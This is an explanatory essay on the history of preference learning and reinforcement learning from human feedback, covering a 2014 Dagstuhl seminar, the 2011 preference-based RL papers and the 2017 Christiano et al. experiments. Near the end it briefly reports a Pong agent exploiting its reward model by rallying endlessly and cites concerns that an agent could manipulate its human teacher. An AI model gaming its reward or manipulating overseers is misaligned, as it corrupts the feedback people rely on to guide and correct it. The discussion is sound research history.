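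Hüllermeier and Słowiński's review compares the two fields systematically, but not by experiment. They write that comparing the fields' end results "would not be meaningful", because the fields have no common context of use and there is no objective truth to reach. The 2014 plan did not require such a comparison, so this objection doesn't rule it out. The objection also seems too pessimistic, since researchers could still compare how many questions each method requires or how stable its recommendations are.

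The review's table expands the one from Dagstuhl but omits the column for conjoint analysis. The focus of preference learning has changed from "predictions" to "accurate prescriptions", and according to the text, machine learning with a human in the loop is gaining popularity.

The review also describes many methods that combine the two fields. One approach takes a utility function from MCDA and adds a model of how people make mistakes. The probability that someone says they like an alternative with utility U is

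P(like) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(U − β)))

where β is the utility at which the person is equally likely to say yes or no, and γ is how precisely the answers follow the utility. An algorithm can then learn from contradictory answers, while the decision maker can still see how each criterion affects the result.

Researchers from both fields also kept meeting at the DA2PL workshops ("from Decision Analysis to Preference Learning"). The series began before the seminar, with a workshop in Mons in November 2012, and all four of that workshop's invited speakers later came to Dagstuhl. The DA2PL website lists five further meetings between 2014 and 2022, and a seventh in Brussels in April 2026. De Smet and Pirlot (2026), in *DA2PL 2026 Workshop*, announced four invited talks for the Brussels meeting. Sanner and Sébastien Destercke, who had both spoken at Dagstuhl, gave two of them, and another, by Aadirupa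 Saha, was on AI alignment with preference-based learning.

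## The seminar's place in the history of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known for its part in training chatbots, trains an AI system towards a goal that people define by judging its behaviour, often by choosing the better of two examples. At least seven participants in the 2014 seminar had written about training agents from comparisons before they came to Dagstuhl, but the programme had no talk on the subject. Although preference learning is related to RLHF through its use of pairwise comparisons, the seminar seems to have been more a meeting of people who had begun this work elsewhere and came to discuss other topics than a step towards RLHF.

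### Two papers from 2011

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot or a program) observes its surroundings, takes an action, and occasionally receives a number called a reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. Someone has to choose the reward values, and *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites a simulation of cancer treatment in which other researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. That number is hard to defend, and those researchers had themselves noticed that such choices strongly influenced the results.

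Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two papers that independently introduced this idea in 2011. Both appeared at that year's ECML/PKDD, the conference where the preference learning workshops had started.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. They expected no good simulator for this, and a human expert can hardly demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do. But an expert can watch two behaviours and see which is better. Their method repeats four steps:

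1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the policies demonstrated earlier.
3. An algorithm learns to score policies in agreement with the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own and picks the next one to demonstrate, based on its score and on how much it differs from earlier ones.

The algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings and records the fraction of time the robot spends in each group. A policy's score is a weighted sum of these fractions. The algorithm tries to choose weights that make the preferred policy in each pair score at least 1 higher than the other. Suppose the robot spends 80% of its time facing a wall and 20% in a corridor under policy P, and 30% and 70% under policy Q. If the expert prefers Q, the corridor's weight must exceed the wall's by at least 2.

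In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. It needed 140 when it used only the expert's direct judgements, without the learned score. In a task where two robots had to explore together, the speed-up was about tenfold.

The other 2011 paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, treated the choice of an action as label ranking, with the state as the context and the actions as the labels. The policy ranks the actions for each state, just as the label ranker in the first section ranked four wines for each meal. The method tries different actions in the same state, follows the current policy afterwards, and compares the outcomes. It then trains a ranker on these comparisons, uses the ranker as the new policy and starts again.

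The 2012 article, a fuller version of this paper, compares the method with an older one that learned only from states where one action was clearly better than all the others. The new method could also learn which of two mediocre actions was better, so in a pole-balancing task with nine actions it could use 78% of the sampled states, compared with 27% for the older method.

The article also returns to the cancer simulation, without the −60. One course of treatment is better than another if the patient survives only with the first. When the patient survives with both, the first is better if it is at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size. Otherwise the two are incomparable. This is close to the dominance relation from Słowiński's tutorial. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than random doses or any of four constant doses.

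The two papers contributed the idea of learning behaviour from comparisons, but no human made the comparisons in their experiments. A program took the expert's place in the robot tasks, and the preferences in the others came from simulated outcomes.

### What the participants talked about instead

The word "reinforcement" does not appear in the seminar report by Fürnkranz and colleagues. Schloss Dagstuhl's preliminary programme lists no talk on reinforcement learning either, although the organisers fitted in a few impromptu talks, one of which may have covered it.

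The session "Preferences and Bandits", with the talks by Ailon and Busa-Fekete, came fairly close to RLHF. In a bandit problem, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and learns from the result, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next. Kaufmann and colleagues have a section on treating RLHF for generative models as a bandit problem. In that treatment, a chatbot receives a prompt, gives a whole answer as its single action, and gets one judgement.

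Sebag's talk was the closest in method to RLHF. It was about finding the best design when each evaluation takes a lot of time or effort, for example because it requires a long engineering simulation or a person's opinion. A search algorithm can get by with fewer evaluations by using a *surrogate model*, a learned approximation of the real objective that is quicker to compute.

Sebag argued that this approximation only has to put the designs in the right order. Suppose three designs have costs of 1, 10 and 1,000. Their logarithms (to base 10) are 0, 1 and 3, and the best design is the same on either scale. Ordinary regression would be a different problem on each scale, and on the first, the fit would depend mostly on the error at 1,000. A model trained on comparisons gets the same data in both cases.

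Sebag and co-workers combined such a model with CMA-ES, a search algorithm that draws a batch of random candidates, ranks them, and shifts its sampling distribution towards the best ones. CMA-ES also needs only the ranking, so rescaling the objective doesn't change the whole procedure as long as the order stays the same.

The approach in Sebag's talk is much like the 2011 robot method, which also learned a score from comparisons and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for policies that scored highly. But Sebag's talk was about single designs rather than sequences of actions, and in the engineering problems a computer supplies the comparisons.

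Half a year before the seminar, in Reykjavik, Sebag had given a talk on reinforcement learning with a human teacher, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013), joint work with Akrour and Schoenauer. Sebag spoke on a different subject at Dagstuhl, and the report gives no reason for the change.

### The 2017 experiments

The paper that later authors often cite as the start of RLHF came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the real reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

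- The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a *reward model*.
- A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not be compared.
- The reward model, a neural network, trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

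The reward model gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward, and the total over the clip serves as the clip's utility in the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimises the loss

−Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are 0.5, and pairs that the person could not compare are left out. With totals of 2 and 1, which give clip 1 a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 if the person did choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so the second answer pushes the model much harder to change its rewards.

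People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They also trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train an agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. Each answer took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. Across all the experiments with human feedback on standard tasks, the feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

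The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons the agents improved substantially on most of the seven games, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human feedback than a standard algorithm did with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

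The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. No reward for backflips existed, and it seems hard to write one.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour, Sebag and co-authors, *APRIL* (2012) and "Programming by feedback" (2014). They made three main changes:

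- *Clips instead of whole runs.* The earlier experiments asked people to compare complete runs. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already suggested in 2011 that what an expert likes may be a fragment of a run.
- *A neural network as the reward model.* The earlier reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, which was enough for small problems with up to four degrees of freedom. The new tasks had dozens, or used the Atari screen with no hand-coded features.
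- *Different training methods.* Deep networks required other reinforcement learning algorithms, several reward models instead of one, and training that did not stop to wait for the human.

### Two histories of RLHF

Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF starts its history with TAMER, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's system, which predates both 2011 papers. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and gives positive or negative signals about its actions. The system learns to predict these signals, and the agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. Kaufmann and colleagues place TAMER among earlier methods because it learns from direct ratings, while their survey covers more indirect ways of inferring a goal.

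The best starting point for a history of RLHF depends on which part of the method seems essential. TAMER is a better starting point than the 2011 papers if the essential part is a real person teaching a machine, since those papers used simulated judgements. If it is learning an objective from comparisons and then optimising that objective, the work by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag is the better choice.

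Hüllermeier co-wrote both one of the 2011 papers and the survey that calls them the origin of RLHF, so the survey is not neutral. But Christiano and colleagues had no such interest, and they also named Akrour and Sebag's work as their model. They called TAMER's algorithm "less similar" to theirs. They gave less credit to the label-ranking work by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, which they treated as part of a more general line of research on preferences.

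Another important source for them was a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which had already used comparisons of short segments of behaviour. Their way of asking for feedback closely follows that paper's. None of the three attended the seminar, so even a history of RLHF that starts from comparisons includes people who were not there.

The name "RLHF" cannot settle the seminar's place in the history of RLHF. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term came into use only around 2021 and at first meant much the same as "preference-based reinforcement learning", which is what Christiano and colleagues had called their own work.

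### Did the seminar make a difference?

The strongest evidence against a large influence is that work on preference-based reinforcement learning began before the seminar. Sebag, Cheng, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had published on the subject in 2011, and Christian Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote a preliminary survey of it in 2013. The other two of the seven, Busa-Fekete and Paul Weng, were working on it with Cheng and Hüllermeier. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2014), Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues developed a way to select good policies using only comparisons of sample runs, even when the preferences between policies form a cycle. The paper was published after the seminar, but the journal had received it on 3 March 2013, exactly a year before the first talks at Dagstuhl.

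The two groups behind the 2011 papers also knew each other's work. The 2012 article discusses the method of Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag at length, and *APRIL* cites the paper by Cheng and colleagues, along with work by Viappiani, another later participant.

The seminar could conceivably have influenced only one source of the 2017 method, "Programming by feedback", which appeared later in 2014. But the title of Sebag's Reykjavik talk suggests that the work on robots with fallible teachers was already under way in 2013.

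Christiano and colleagues cite six works by participants, four of which predate the seminar. They do not cite the seminar report, and their acknowledgements do not mention the seminar or any participant. These omissions are weaker evidence than the dates, because researchers rarely cite a collection of abstracts, and an idea can pass through several people before it reaches a paper.

Later co-authorship is weak evidence of the seminar's influence. In 2017 Wirth, Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Fürnkranz published a full survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, which brought together people from both of the 2011 groups. But Akrour was not at Dagstuhl, and had since moved to TU Darmstadt, where Wirth and Fürnkranz worked. Their shared university and subject are enough to explain the collaboration, and the 2013 survey shows that work leading to it began before the seminar. Weng and Hüllermeier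 both worked on the 2023 survey, but they were already co-authors in 2013.

The seminar may have had some influence on RLHF, since a week of conversation leaves few traces. Sebag and Fürnkranz, for example, may well have talked about robots informally. The known record can be explained without such a conversation, but a paper or recollection crediting one would be a reason to reconsider.

### RLHF and the table of 2014

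The participants' table of disciplines helps show what RLHF changed. Some of its entries for preference learning describe RLHF well. The data are noisy, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that 10% of answers were random, and using a large network requires only weak assumptions about what people like. The table lists the learning domain as a population, and Christiano and colleagues likewise pooled answers from several contractors in one reward model. They suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason human feedback did slightly worse than simulated feedback on most Atari games.

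The table's entry on success criteria fits RLHF badly. It says that researchers judge a preference learning model by its accuracy on data, which works as long as the model only predicts. In RLHF, an agent searches for whatever the model scores highly, so it can end up doing things that were never in the data. A reward model can therefore predict judgements of old clips well and still be a poor guide to new behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces the problem, as long as people can see what is wrong with the new behaviour.

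This makes RLHF interactive, whereas the table's entry for user interaction in preference learning is "typically not". Interaction with a human was characteristic of MCDA. Greco saw it as part of the method that the questions help shape the decision maker's preferences. In RLHF the same effect is a risk, because the agent is trained to get favorable answers, whereas an MCDA adviser has no stake in them. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that an agent could learn to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or to exploit the teacher's mistakes.

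The table also describes preference learning's applications as "typically not safety-critical". Kaufmann and colleagues discuss human feedback as a way to avoid badly specified rewards in healthcare and self-driving cars, where these could injure people. They also say RLHF has been decisive in directing large language models towards human objectives.

Language models have also revived the choice between the two routes to a ranking. Christiano and colleagues took the first route by learning a utility function, the reward model. Its practical advantage is that the agent can practise for thousands of hours on predicted rewards while people judge only a tiny part of what it does. Training a policy on the feedback without a separate reward model was rare for a long time. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it has attracted new interest mainly for fine-tuning language models.
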